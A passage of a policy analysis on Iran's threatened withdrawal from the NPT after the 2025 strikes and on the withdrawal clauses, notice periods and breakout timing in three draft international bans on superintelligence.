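Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve treaties and gives the Supreme Leader the final word on the state's general policies. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that once the state's leadership decided to leave the treaty, parliament would pass an urgent bill to give officials legal cover (Kommersant). Parliament can move quickly when the leadership wants it to. For example, the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA was in force eight days after the fighting of June 2025 ended.

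The Assembly of Experts can choose and dismiss a Leader, but it does not make foreign policy. Its November statement asked officials to act on the public's demands "in accordance with the Leader's guidance", according to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*. The endorsement gives Mojtaba Khamenei clerical support if he chooses to leave the treaty, but does not force him to.

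Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defense and foreign policy, told Al Jazeera in September that Iran's decision on withdrawal would depend on U.S. behavior (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). He said that Iran still observed the late Ali Khamenei's religious decree against atomic weapons, but added, "we do not know what will happen in the future". He has also warned that Iran might leave the treaty if military operations against it resumed (Sputnik's Chinese service, 23 November 2026).

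This division of roles suits a government that wants to threaten to withdraw without committing to it. Lawmakers can demand immediate withdrawal while the foreign ministry assures other governments that Iran is still a party. When a reporter asked Baghaei in October whether the bill was meant to put diplomatic pressure on the IAEA, he replied that the debate was "very serious" (Sputnik's Persian service).

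### Why threatening may pay better than leaving

Several analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) doubt that Iran intends to leave the treaty. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, thinks the talk of withdrawal is mainly meant to extract concessions from Washington and especially European governments. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, argues that Iran's current position is more useful than withdrawal, because limiting inspections while remaining a member keeps others uncertain about its capabilities and intentions. Withdrawal would turn a dispute over compliance into an open declaration of intent. Russia made a similar calculation when it suspended New START instead of leaving it.

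A notice under Article X would start a three-month notice period, during which Iran would still have to give the IAEA full access. The Security Council would probably meet soon, though Russia or China could veto any order to stay in the treaty. At the end of the period, Iran's safeguards agreement would lapse. Withdrawal would not end the older Security Council resolutions against enrichment, since they do not depend on NPT membership. The Council's sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, but Iran, Russia and China deny that the resolutions are back in force.

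The three-month notice period would also give Israel and the United States a date by which to decide whether to strike. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take withdrawal as a sign that Iran wanted to build nuclear weapons or keep that option open. The Iran scholar Sina Azodi argues that leaving would not necessarily mean an immediate decision to build a bomb (ExchangeMonitor's *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns* (2026)). He may be right, but a government planning a strike might not wait to find out. When North Korea gave notice in 2003, it may already have had one or two weapons, and its artillery could reach Seoul. Iran would have no nuclear deterrent during the three months, and it would face two enemies that had already bombed it.

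Exit would also strain relations with the countries that help Iran most. Russia supplies the reactor at Bushehr, and Bayat expects such cooperation to become harder, politically and legally, if Iran leaves. Kommersant reports that the Kremlin does not want Iran to withdraw. Baghaei has said that Iran would consult Moscow and Beijing but would decide for itself.

So far Iran has gained little visible from the threat. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council while a withdrawal bill was already before parliament. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed sites*). Iran has threatened to leave so often without doing so that other governments have reason to discount the threat.

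Fear of attack also restrains Iran less than it once did. Both times Israel and the United States struck, Iran was a party to the treaty and had given no notice of withdrawal. The second attack came two days after a round of talks. If Iran's leaders came to believe that they would be attacked again whatever they did, giving notice would add little to the danger. Rezaei's warning that renewed attacks could lead to withdrawal is consistent with this reasoning.

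### Did membership protect Iran?

The 130 lawmakers gave four reasons for leaving: international bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear facilities, enemies had attacked those facilities and killed Iranian scientists, Iran had not received the peaceful benefits that the NPT promises, and IAEA inspections had been used for espionage and political pressure. They wrote that accepting maximum supervision had brought Iran "not the slightest security" and had helped its enemies find targets (Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, makes a milder case in *War on Iran has triggered a fundamental crisis of trust* (2026). He calls Iran the most intensively monitored state under IAEA safeguards for over two decades and sees the treaty's crisis as one of political trust.

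The NPT contains no commitment to defend its members. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy, while the UN Charter's ban on attacking another country protects members and non-members alike. But IAEA member states resolved in 1985 and 1990 that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities under safeguards violates the Charter, and Grossi reminded the board of those resolutions on the day Israel struck. Israel never joined the NPT, but the United States is one of the treaty's three depositaries. An attack on inspected nuclear facilities is also much more closely related to the treaty's subject matter than anything North Korea cited to justify withdrawal in 1993 or 2003.

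The espionage complaint is harder to assess. Inspectors inevitably learn what a plant contains, and governments may pass that information on. But the locations of Natanz, Fordow and the main Isfahan complex had been public for more than fifteen years, so an attacker did not need the IAEA to find them.

Western governments answer that Iran broke its obligations first. The IAEA board's June 2025 finding covered Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material from earlier secret work. In November 2024, Iran retaliated for an earlier censure by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent, for which it has no obvious civilian need. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, said after the referral that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

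Iran committed serious breaches before the bombing, but the safeguards system's remedy for a breach is referral to the Security Council, and no resolution authorized force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board called on Iran to "urgently remedy its non-compliance", and Israel attacked the next day. Iran's 60 percent enrichment was declared and under inspection at the time, and the NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment.

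The bombing does not excuse everything Iran has done since. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". But according to the IAEA's June report, inspectors also had no access to ten declared facilities that the 2025 strikes had not touched.

### What inspectors can still see

| Item | Last firm knowledge | Position in autumn 2026 |
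|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount and location unverified |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Inspected until June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged; no access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared 12 June 2025 | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | Open to inspectors until February 2021 | No access |
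| Tehran research reactor | Undamaged in June 2025 | Iran refuses access |
| Bushehr power plant | Inspected in September and October 2026 | Regular inspections continue |

The 440.9-kilogram figure was reliable when the IAEA calculated it, since inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated only the rest. Iran also had 184 kilograms enriched to 20 percent and about 6,000 kilograms enriched to 5 percent. In June 2026 Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Early that year, satellite pictures had shown regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium.

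The IAEA has grown more concerned about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which diplomats believe is inside the tunnels. In its November report, seen by Reuters, the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the November report in Persian, pointed out that the agency's inability to verify the material does not prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons.

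Iran's missing stock of 60 percent enriched uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Further enriching enough of it for one bomb would take about 60 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment, compared with more than 5,000 if Iran started from natural uranium. If an advanced centrifuge does five units a year, 170 of them could do this in under four weeks. Iran would need a working enrichment plant, and nobody has shown that it has one. It would then have to turn the uranium gas into metal and build a device, which would take longer.

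The three months' notice would therefore give little warning of a bomb. Iran could enrich the uranium during the notice period or secretly beforehand, and inspectors who cannot visit the plants would not see it. The other parties were in a similar position in 2003, since North Korea had already told inspectors to leave. Satellites and spies would probably give earlier warning than an Article X notice, though the notice would make the change of policy official.

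### What force delayed and what it changed

One draft ban on superintelligence treats the strikes on Iran as a precedent for enforcement, so their results matter. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors had been able to visit. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear sites. Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran had not tested a weapon or given notice of withdrawal, probably partly because it feared another attack.

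The length of the delay is uncertain. The strikes did not destroy Iranian engineers' knowledge, and the enriched uranium may have survived. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has, because inspectors lost the ability to monitor centrifuge production more than four years before the strikes.

The attacks set back inspections far more than they limited Iran's legal freedom to leave the treaty. Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for nearly all of Iran's most dangerous nuclear material, but afterwards it could account for none of it. North Korea's freeze had kept its plants idle under inspection without an attack. The June 2026 memorandum might have led to a similar arrangement for Iran's uranium.

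The strikes also seem to have weakened Iran's wish to stay in the treaty, although its threats to withdraw are much older. The 130 signatories hold about 45 percent of the 290 seats in parliament, and the call to withdraw has spread to the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the Supreme Leader. Some of the old arguments for staying have also become weaker. The Stimson Center's *Iranians debate whether its time to develop nuclear weapons* reported Ghahremanpour's warning in 2024 that European governments could respond to withdrawal by restoring UN sanctions. Those sanctions returned in 2025 even though Iran had not withdrawn, so the threat of restoring them can no longer deter it from leaving.

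One lawmaker, Abolfazl Zohrevand, claims that the strikes have already pushed Iran out of the treaty and that it need not announce anything (Minval Politika). He is legally wrong, because an attack by other states does not end a country's membership and Article X requires notice. But his view shows that some Iranian politicians think Iran has little left to give up by leaving.

Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that states unsure of American protection may want their own nuclear weapons to deter attack. They can see that Iran stayed in the treaty without a bomb and was attacked twice, while North Korea left, built one and has not been attacked. Iran's secrecy and its conflict with Israel explain much of that difference, but a government worried about its survival may not find that reassuring.

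If inspectors do not return, the United States and Israel will have to rely on intelligence to learn whether Iran is enriching again and on further strikes to stop it. Each strike might gain more time, but according to Rezaei it would also bring Iran closer to giving notice of withdrawal.

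## The exit articles in draft bans on superintelligence

No ban on superintelligence is in force, but researchers have drafted or outlined some, and at least three of these proposals include terms for withdrawal. By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit it.

The United States and China announced the talks in September, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. Both expected the next exchange by November. The American name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI. According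 to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

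Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The two leaders were due to meet in December for the fourth time that year (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

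### What the MIRI draft would ban

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed of the three proposals. It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It contains a treaty text with a commentary on each article. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

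The draft's main limit would bar anyone from training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. People could go on using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale. Because better training methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable.

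Parties would have to place their AI chips where inspectors could watch them. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size running at half its peak speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

An Executive Council, whose first members would be only the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could amend it by consensus. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A Coalition Technical Body would be responsible for inspections and could change definitions and thresholds unless the council vetoed the change.

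### Article XV, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives the agreement unlimited duration. The researchers hope that governments will eventually lift the limits, and they suggest conditions for doing so, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and a single AI project under global monitoring. Article XV includes none of these conditions.

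Paragraph 2 of the MIRI treaty's exit article copies the NPT's supreme-interest clause almost word for word. The notice period is 12 months, as in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, compared with three months in the NPT. The departing state must notify the Coalition Technical Body but does not have to describe the extraordinary events that led it to withdraw, so it could leave without disclosing whether it feared a rival's secret project or no longer wanted inspections. The 1963 test ban also had no duty to give reasons, but the NPT's negotiators added one.

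Paragraph 3 goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier withdrawal articles. During the 12 months, the departing state must help the technical body and the council's members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either transfer every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit and its advanced chipmaking equipment to council-approved control or permanently disable them. The state would therefore lose the data centers that run its ordinary AI services as well as any that could train a superintelligence, though as a party it could have kept them under monitoring.

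After North Korea left the NPT, France proposed that a departing state return any nuclear equipment its suppliers had provided. Under paragraph 3, a departing state would also lose equipment it had built itself.

Read literally, paragraph 3 would prevent anyone from ever issuing the certificate, because the departing state must be unable to deploy any system above the treaty's thresholds. One such system is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Anyone can download it, and it runs on a single H100. A more serious gap is that the draft has no provision for a departing state that refuses to give up its chips. Paragraph 2 does not make withdrawal depend on the certificate, so a government could give notice, keep its data centers and declare after 12 months that it had left. The other parties would reply that it had violated the treaty while still a party, and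 its status could remain in dispute for as long as North Korea's has.

Under paragraph 4, a state that has left "remains subject to Protective Actions" if credible evidence indicates that it is working toward superintelligence.

A second version, *Article XV* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, differs mainly in who supervises a withdrawal. It assigns this to an international agency, the ISIA, whereas the paper's version also involves the members of the Executive Council. If the United States withdrew under the paper's version, it would have to let Chinese officials help certify that it had no AI chips left, and China would have a say in where those chips went.

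### Protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft authorizes protective actions to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Except in an emergency, parties should first try milder measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centers by military force.

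Any party may act alone, without the council's permission, if it has "credible evidence" that a state or private group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits, or "imminently intends" to. The target need not be a party to the treaty. Because the acting state weighs the evidence itself before it acts, enforcement under the draft is nearly as self-judging as withdrawal.

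The draft also limits how parties may use force. A state that uses force must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the threat has ended. It may not use the operation to take territory or resources or to change a regime. If it keeps to these rules, the other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the operation as aggression. The council reviews each operation afterwards and may, for example, call for sanctions if the force was unnecessary or disproportionate. But the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, the states best able to carry out such operations.

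Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when "an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and many governments reject the use of force against dangers that are not yet imminent. The Charter also prevails over any other treaty that conflicts with it. Lawyers could argue that a state that ratifies the agreement consents in advance to strikes on its territory. That argument is weaker for a state that has withdrawn and fails for a state that never joined.

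The precedents the researchers cite do not settle the question either. One is the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which no treaty authorized. Another is Resolution 1718 against North Korea, which they cite for their rule that a state stays exposed after leaving, but that was a decision by the Security Council, not by individual states.

### A right to leave without the means to use it

In 1963 Harriman wanted an exit clause so that the United States could resume testing if China tested. The MIRI draft also gives states a legal right to leave, but it rules out nearly everything a state would want to do by leaving. If a government learns that a rival is secretly training a forbidden model, that is clearly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject matter, so the government may give notice. It must then spend 12 months surrendering or disabling its own chips while the rival keeps training.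 If it tries to match the rival, it exposes itself to protective actions.

A state that left would still free its scientists from the treaty's research rules and interviews, and inspectors could no longer demand entry to suspected sites within 24 hours. It would also be released from its promise not to retaliate against protective actions. A country with few chips might find these freedoms worth leaving for, but one that feared a rival would do better to stay, ask the council for an inspection and, if that failed, take protective action itself. However, a short-notice inspection needs the council's consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory.

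The researchers intended to make leaving unattractive. They expect that if one country withdrew and raced to superintelligence, others might follow, and they conclude that the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal". But they doubt that barriers are enough. North Korea accepted sanctions in order to have its bomb, and they see no reason to assume that every government would behave differently. The duties in paragraph 3 also depend on the cooperation of a state that has already decided to leave.

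For governments that want more certainty, Scher and colleagues describe methods that would not need the departing state's cooperation:

- American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's monitored clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips.
- Manufacturers could build new AI chips with hardware locks that need regular approval from several governments. If a state left, the others would stop approving and its chips would stop working.
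- Parties could place their most important AI data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

A government could use a kill switch in a trade dispute or on the first day of a war, and the other side would have to plan for that. Locks on new chips would not restrict older chips. Data centers abroad are only as safe as the host country, which both sides would put under great pressure in a crisis. The researchers left all of these methods out of their draft, which they describe as sticking to "minimal deterrence methods".

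### Finke's four months

The MIRI researchers mainly feared that a state would leave a treaty in order to build superintelligence. Finke, writing in July 2026, worried more that a treaty might trap its members while an outsider overtook them.

He assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a compute limit, that some states outside the agreement have a much smaller but real ability to develop AI, and that no member can switch off another's data centers. His agreement lasts five years, during which a new organization works out the conditions under which AI development could safely resume. The conditions must address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption of society. If the parties cannot agree on them by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Before the agreement ends, a party may withdraw on four months' notice because of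 extraordinary events.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from a scenario in which an outside state that was far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data center for them. The members need to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, he notes that the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data center takes 12 months, and that the fastest completed construction of a leading AI data center took about four. He bases the notice period on the shorter time.

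By this calculation, a member that spotted the construction on its first day and gave notice at once would be free of the treaty just as the new data center opened. A government that needed two months to confirm the satellite pictures and persuade its cabinet would be two months late. It would presumably still have better models and more experienced engineers than the newcomer, so it might keep its lead despite the delay. Finke adds that the notice period would need revision if data centers could be built faster, or if chip monitoring gave members earlier warning of an outsider's buildup.

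He also grades seven kinds of conditions for relaxing or ending the limits. He grades them on whether they track a real fall in the dangers of AI (accuracy), whether everybody can tell when they have been met (verifiability), whether they leave each state some control over how long it is bound (sovereignty), and whether they have precedent in earlier treaties.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
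|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for AI's dangers | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

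Finke considers accuracy the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The supreme-interest clause therefore does badly on his most important criterion and best on the next. The grades are his own judgments and are not always consistent. For example, he rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

The clause's low marks for accuracy and verifiability are also less damaging than they look. Accuracy measures whether a condition shows that AI has become safe to develop, whereas a supreme-interest clause is meant to let one state leave while the treaty continues for the rest. Verifiability is low because other governments cannot check whether the extraordinary events are serious enough, but a self-judging clause does not require them to.

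Finke would drop the clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up. He expects the members to press others to join, so this could well happen. But his reasoning overlooks danger from inside the treaty. A member that secretly trained a forbidden model would threaten the others at least as much as an outsider would, and Harriman's first draft in 1963 covered both threats. Without an exit clause, the other members would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's rules on material breach and prove the violation, or at least defend their accusation. In a treaty that lasts only five years, they might prefer to wait for it to expire.

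His appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires only three. His proposed four months would be one month longer than the NPT's notice period, not two months shorter as the appendix implies.

### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is one of the earlier treaty texts. Miotti wrote it while working at the AI company Conjecture, though Finke credits it to Miotti and Wasil. It drew on the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and another treaty outline from the same year.

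Like the MIRI text, the 2023 draft sets a limit of 10^24 operations. It also requires regulation of developers whose systems exceed 10^21 operations, and bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little computing they need. States would report the size and location of large concentrations of AI chips, but could own any number of them. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it, and the parties would negotiate an international agency later. The agency could lift the limit once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

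Article XIII, the exit article, repeats the supreme-interest clause and, like the NPT, requires a statement of the extraordinary events. The departing state notifies the UN Secretary-General and leaves six months after he receives the notice. Miotti added no duty to give up chips and no threat of force. A party could buy chips and build data centers for years, report them honestly, and withdraw with all of them. North Korea prepared in a similar way under the NPT, except that it hid part of the work.

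### The three exits compared

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Form | Treaty text | Treaty text with commentary | Recommendations |
| Duration | No end date | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Ground for leaving | Supreme interests | Supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months |
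| Statement of events | Required | Not required | Left open |
| Before leaving | No further duties | Surrender or disable chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | No further duties |
| After leaving | No special rule | Protective actions remain possible | No special rule |

Finke's notice period is short so that a departing state can answer a threat in time, while the MIRI researchers chose a long one to give the state time to remove or disable its chip clusters under supervision. In Finke's scenario of a fast-growing outsider, a party to the MIRI treaty would stay in and help the other parties stop the outsider, by force if necessary.

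### Which of them a government would sign

Helfer argued that an exit clause makes a treaty safer to join. Finke thinks such clauses matter especially for AI, since a government's view of the risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other fields. Governments will therefore want a plausible way out. On this reasoning, the 2023 draft and Finke's proposal are the easiest to sign. Finke's would also expire automatically, so a government could tell its parliament that the sacrifice was temporary.

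A government that gains an easy exit also has to grant one to its rivals. Under the 2023 draft, Beijing might get six months' warning that every American data center was about to resume unlimited training. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries left at once, the United States would probably start from the better position, so China has more reason to want a long notice period or a surrender of chips. The United States would lose much of its lead while a ban was in force, which gives it more reason to keep its exit easy.

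How much a government wants an exit also depends on how dangerous it believes superintelligence is. Finke expects states that are more convinced of the risk to care less about sovereignty, and notes that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept IAEA inspectors. A government certain that superintelligence would kill its own citizens would not want the freedom to build it and would care only about binding other states, which the MIRI draft does best. A government with doubts would permanently lose data centers worth many billions of dollars if it later changed its mind.

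Neither Washington nor Beijing has that certainty. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to halt AI development. Trump's condition in November 2026 that rules must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" would by itself rule out their Article XV. An American president would also need two-thirds of the Senate to accept that a council including China would decide where American chips went if the United States ever withdrew. In 1963 Harriman doubted that senators would accept a treaty with no exit, and today's senators would probably regard this one as close to that.

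Smaller countries face a different calculation. Article XII applies to them whether they join or not, so refusing to sign would not protect them, while joining could give them access to AI for permitted uses. Most have little to surrender. But the Executive Council could change their obligations without their agreement, and they could protest only by withdrawing. Withdrawal would be very costly for the Netherlands or South Korea, which would have to hand over or disable the advanced chipmaking equipment on which large parts of their industry depend.

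Of the three, Finke's terms are probably the closest to what the United States and China might accept if they decided to limit AI in the next few years. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to start with their full treaty. They outline a path that begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure communication channels, notices of large training runs and pilot inspections, all before any binding ban. The incident channel announced in September and the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen resemble the first of these steps.

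If a first treaty had an easy exit, governments might find it hard to tighten that exit later. NPT members have refused to amend Article X for fear of reopening the rest of the treaty. With a five-year term, negotiators would at least have to reconsider the exit article on a known date.

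## Whether a ban could hold a state that thought a breakthrough was near

The three proposed bans on superintelligence would require a withdrawing state to give four, six or twelve months' notice. A notice period helps the other parties only if they can do something useful in that time. A government that thought it was about to build superintelligence would also have strong reasons to continue in secret without giving notice.

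### Notice, detection and breakout

Notice and inspections protect the other parties if they can detect a breakout and respond before the state has what the ban forbids. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates the time available for this in a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart its own program before the follower catches up. Gan calculates that a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to catch up, twice its lag. About four-fifths of its early progress would come from picking up the leader's methods, and it would have less to pick up as it got closer.

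The catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. Gan assumes their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more chips to run on. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year and 5.7 months after two. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same throughout.

If the leader may restart only by withdrawing from the treaty, it must wait out the notice period while the cheater catches up. Subtracting that period from Gan's figures for the catch-up time gives the time the leader has to discover the cheating.

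| Follower starts cheating | If the leader can restart at once | With 4 months' notice | With 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 8.0 months | No time |
| After 12 months | 8.6 months | 4.6 months | 3.4 months too late |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | 1.7 months | 6.3 months too late |

On these figures, a right to leave on 12 months' notice is useless against a member that cheats, even if the others catch it on the first day. A ban with such a long notice period needs a faster remedy, and the MIRI draft provides for protective action. The parties could also suspend the treaty for material breach, but the Vienna Convention requires three months' notice for that except in cases of special urgency.

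Governments can also take years to act on evidence of cheating. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty, which distinguished collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having a countermeasure ready in time. Washington suspended the INF Treaty about eleven years after it reportedly first had suspicions about Russia's 9M729 missile. The parties to an AI ban might have to complete these steps within a few months.

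Gan took the follower's lag and its 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, so they are not measurements. He also points out that a follower could overtake a leader that waited out a three-year pause and still lose the race later, because the leader's research would run faster once it restarted. The follower's temporary lead would then matter only if the follower could use it before the leader moved ahead again.

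Closer rivals would have less time to respond. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag. With four months' notice, the leader would have less than two weeks to discover the cheating. Twelve months' notice is longer than Finke's estimate of the American lead over China, and longer than the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would need to catch up if the United States paused alone.

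A state that withdraws openly gains less than one that cheats, and the length of the notice period hardly changes its head start. If one member gives notice on 1 January and a rival gives notice two months later, the rival will be free two months after the first state, whether the notice period is four months or twelve. A longer period gives the rival more time to prepare, but the departing state can use that time too, as Japan did to design the battleship Yamato. Negotiators could remove the head start by releasing every member on the day the first one leaves, as the Washington Naval Treaty did, but then any member could end the ban for everyone.

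A country outside the ban may have to build data centers before it can start the banned work. The largest ones now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch tracks. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI aimed to bring its Colossus 2 site in Memphis to one gigawatt within 12 months. If an outsider needed 12 months, a member that had to give four months' notice would have up to eight months to spot the site, confirm what it was and decide to leave, if it wanted to be out of the ban by the time the site was running. A member that had to give 12 months' notice would have no time. If the outsider needed two years, the member would have 20 months with the shorter notice period and 12 with the longer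 one.

Most builders are slower than these. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, reports that building the shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets and that the average wait for electricity is four years. Smaller countries would also run short of power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand would use about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, although they could still run a few gigawatt-scale sites.

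A member of the ban that already has the chips may not need to build anything, so construction times are a poor guide to its breakout time. Under the terms that Finke and Miotti propose, a departing state keeps its data centers. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, could perform 10^24 operations, the training limit in two of the proposals, in about three hours. A training run a thousand times larger would take almost four months. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so nobody can say whether the breakout time would be weeks or years.

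### What a state cannot hand back

Inspectors can keep accounts of uranium and plutonium because a kilogram that leaves one place has to turn up in another. That is how the IAEA found North Korea's discrepancy in 1992. An AI model cannot be tracked this way because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be copied without removing the original. A file of a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. A departing state could hand over the file and keep a copy, and even an honest government could not prove that it had kept none.

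Preventing copies is also hard. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Onni Aarne and James Petrie propose building security devices into AI chips, but they concede that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to get a powerful model out of the protected system. They suggest closely testing about one finished device in a thousand, which would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 doctored devices but only a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a single one.

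Knowledge is even harder to recover. Researchers who have worked out a better training method cannot give it back, and they may be able to explain it to colleagues in an afternoon. The strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment plants but left the engineers' knowledge intact. If inspectors removed a country's chips, its researchers would likewise keep what they had learned.

The drafters therefore concentrate on chips, whose role is roughly that of fissile material in nuclear treaties. Chips are expensive, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. But the number needed falls as methods improve. If better methods kept cutting the computation needed to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^23 after five years, which is below the MIRI draft's limit. The draft also bans research into better methods,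 but inspectors would find that ban much harder to check than a limit on chips, since a few people could break it with little equipment.

### When leaving pays

In a simple model of the decision, a government that stays in the treaty receives the value of cooperation, *c*, every year. It discounts that value by a factor δ, slightly less than 1, for each year it has to wait, so the total value of staying is *c*/(1 − δ).

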